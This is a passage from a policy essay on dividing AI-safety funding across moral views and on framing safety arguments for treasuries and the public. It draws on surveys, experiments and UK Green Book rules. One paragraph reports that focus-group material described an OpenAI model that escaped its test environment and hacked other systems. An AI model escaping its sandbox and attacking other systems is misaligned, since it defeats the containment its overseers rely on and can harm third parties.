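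The shares can depend on how the funder divides up the views. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) gives an example in which an agent can switch a runaway trolley onto another track or do nothing. The agent gives 40 per cent probability to a rule-based morality that requires doing nothing, and 60 per cent to utilitarianism, which requires switching. Each view's vote is the square root of its probability, so switching wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If the rule-based view is split into two versions with 20 per cent each, their votes total 2 × √0.2 = 0.89 and doing nothing wins, though the agent's beliefs haven't changed.

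If a funder divides the budget equally among justifications, the split depends on how finely each one is divided. Giving each of the eight justifications £12.5 million would give commercial reasons three shares, for profit, growth and avoided losses, and human capability only one. Shares in direct proportion to probability avoid this problem, because splitting a justification in two doesn't change the total it receives.

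A fixed split can also waste money. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, argues that it may leave out changes that every view would welcome. Suppose a funder spends £100 million in each of two years, half on well-being and half on preventing catastrophe. Because good projects come up at different times, £50 million buys these amounts:

| | Year one | Year two |
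|---|---|---|
| Well-being | 100,000 WELLBYs | 50,000 WELLBYs |
| Lower chance of extinction | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 1 million |

The even split yields 150,000 WELLBYs and reduces risk by a total of 1.5 in a million. If all the money goes to well-being in year one and to catastrophe prevention in year two, the totals rise to 200,000 and 2 in a million (still assuming that benefits are proportional to spending), which is better according to both views. Sempere accepts that letting views trade would probably fix the even split's shortfall, but sees such fixes as hacks and suspects a deeper problem. Trading also requires the funder to estimate the gains well enough to know which trades to make.

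### Arguing from growth while caring about something else

An official who mainly fears extinction may find that the Treasury listens only to arguments about growth. The official can honestly give a true argument that persuades someone else, and coalitions usually form that way. But the official would be dishonest to cite growth figures they don't believe, or to conceal a purpose that would change how ministers judge the project.

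Using growth to justify alignment research also creates a tactical problem. In the example, £50 million of alignment research adds £60 million to output, so the official can truthfully call it good for growth. But reliability standards cost the same and add £400 million, so a Treasury that believed the growth argument would fund the standards instead.

Campaigners face a similar choice. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend starting with harms people already recognise, such as lost jobs and danger to children, and using the resulting pressure to win rules that also guard against catastrophe. For instance, independent audits introduced after a chatbot-related suicide could later cover more dangerous systems. They warn that such a campaign may stall at shallow measures like age limits on chatbots, which might satisfy the parents who joined it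 without reducing the risk of extinction.

### What framing experiments found

Their advice draws on a survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the strongest and weakest of four messages from a set of 18. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst. Respondents judged which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition, but the survey didn't measure whether anyone did.

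The closest evidence on public spending comes from *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026). In late 2024, they showed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy either an invented political statement about the economic effects of AI and automation or no statement. The changes below are percentage-point differences from the group that saw no statement.

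| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Supported tax credits for innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic (worse jobs, fewer of them) | +6.7 | Not reported here |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +3.6 |
| Optimistic (new jobs, higher productivity) | −2.6 | +3.3 |

An optimistic economic argument therefore increased support for paying companies to innovate but reduced demand for government action overall. That should worry anyone who hopes to fund safety by promising growth. The effects are small, though, compared with the 64 per cent who wanted intervention without seeing any statement. Stated support also rarely led to action. Almost 43 per cent of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 per cent did.

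*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a similar pattern among 2,142 Americans. Positive messages about AI's effect on the environment raised support for subsidising AI-enabled technology and lowered support for regulation.

Warnings about extinction change people's beliefs more clearly than their priorities. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study (3,000 people) and 0.25 points in the third (4,800 people). In the second study (3,000 people), similar headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of 10, but this drop was only borderline significant after correction for multiple tests and did not recur in the third study.

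A real event may help people take the risk of catastrophe seriously. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which the most persuasive case for safeguards began with current problems, then described an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then discussed catastrophe. Focus groups are small, so this is better evidence about how to write a speech than about how the public would vote.

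None of these studies asked people to divide a safety budget. Polls suggest the public may not need an economic argument. People in all seven countries in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reports that 88 per cent of US voters wanted AI evaluated for national security and 87 per cent for its effect on children and families.

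Support for oversight still depends somewhat on how the question is worded. In *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across eight versions of the question.

### Whether economic arguments narrow later funding

An economic argument might secure money for safety but later restrict what that money can buy. Evidence from other fields is mixed. British regional leaders complained for years that the Green Book was holding back public investment outside London and the south-east, according to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on*. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* found no conclusive evidence that the method was biased against particular regions, but called for a review of the discount rate so that projects with long-term benefits would be assessed fairly. The Treasury was judging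 its own manual, so I wouldn't treat this finding as fully clearing the method of bias.

An environmental experiment gives more direct support to the worry. Laurel Evans and colleagues, in *Self-interest and pro-environmental behaviour* (2013), gave people different reasons for sharing cars. Those who read only about the environmental benefits later recycled more than a comparison group, but those who read about saving money did not, even if they had also read about the environment. However, the experiment measured individuals recycling paper, which is very different from a ministry dividing a budget.

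The Green Book's rules show how funding could narrow without bad faith. Officials discount effects on life and health at 1.5 per cent a year instead of the usual 3.5 per cent. A benefit that arrives in 30 years therefore keeps 64 per cent of its value if officials record it as lives saved, but 36 per cent if they record it as output. Slow research loses more value than incident response when its supporters defend it as an investment in growth, because its benefits arrive later.

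Officials must also drop any option that doesn't meet the programme's stated objectives before they compare costs and benefits in detail. If growth is the only objective, they may reject alignment research at that stage and never weigh its effect on extinction risk. An official who wins the money with a growth argument should therefore also get "reducing catastrophic risk" written into the objectives.
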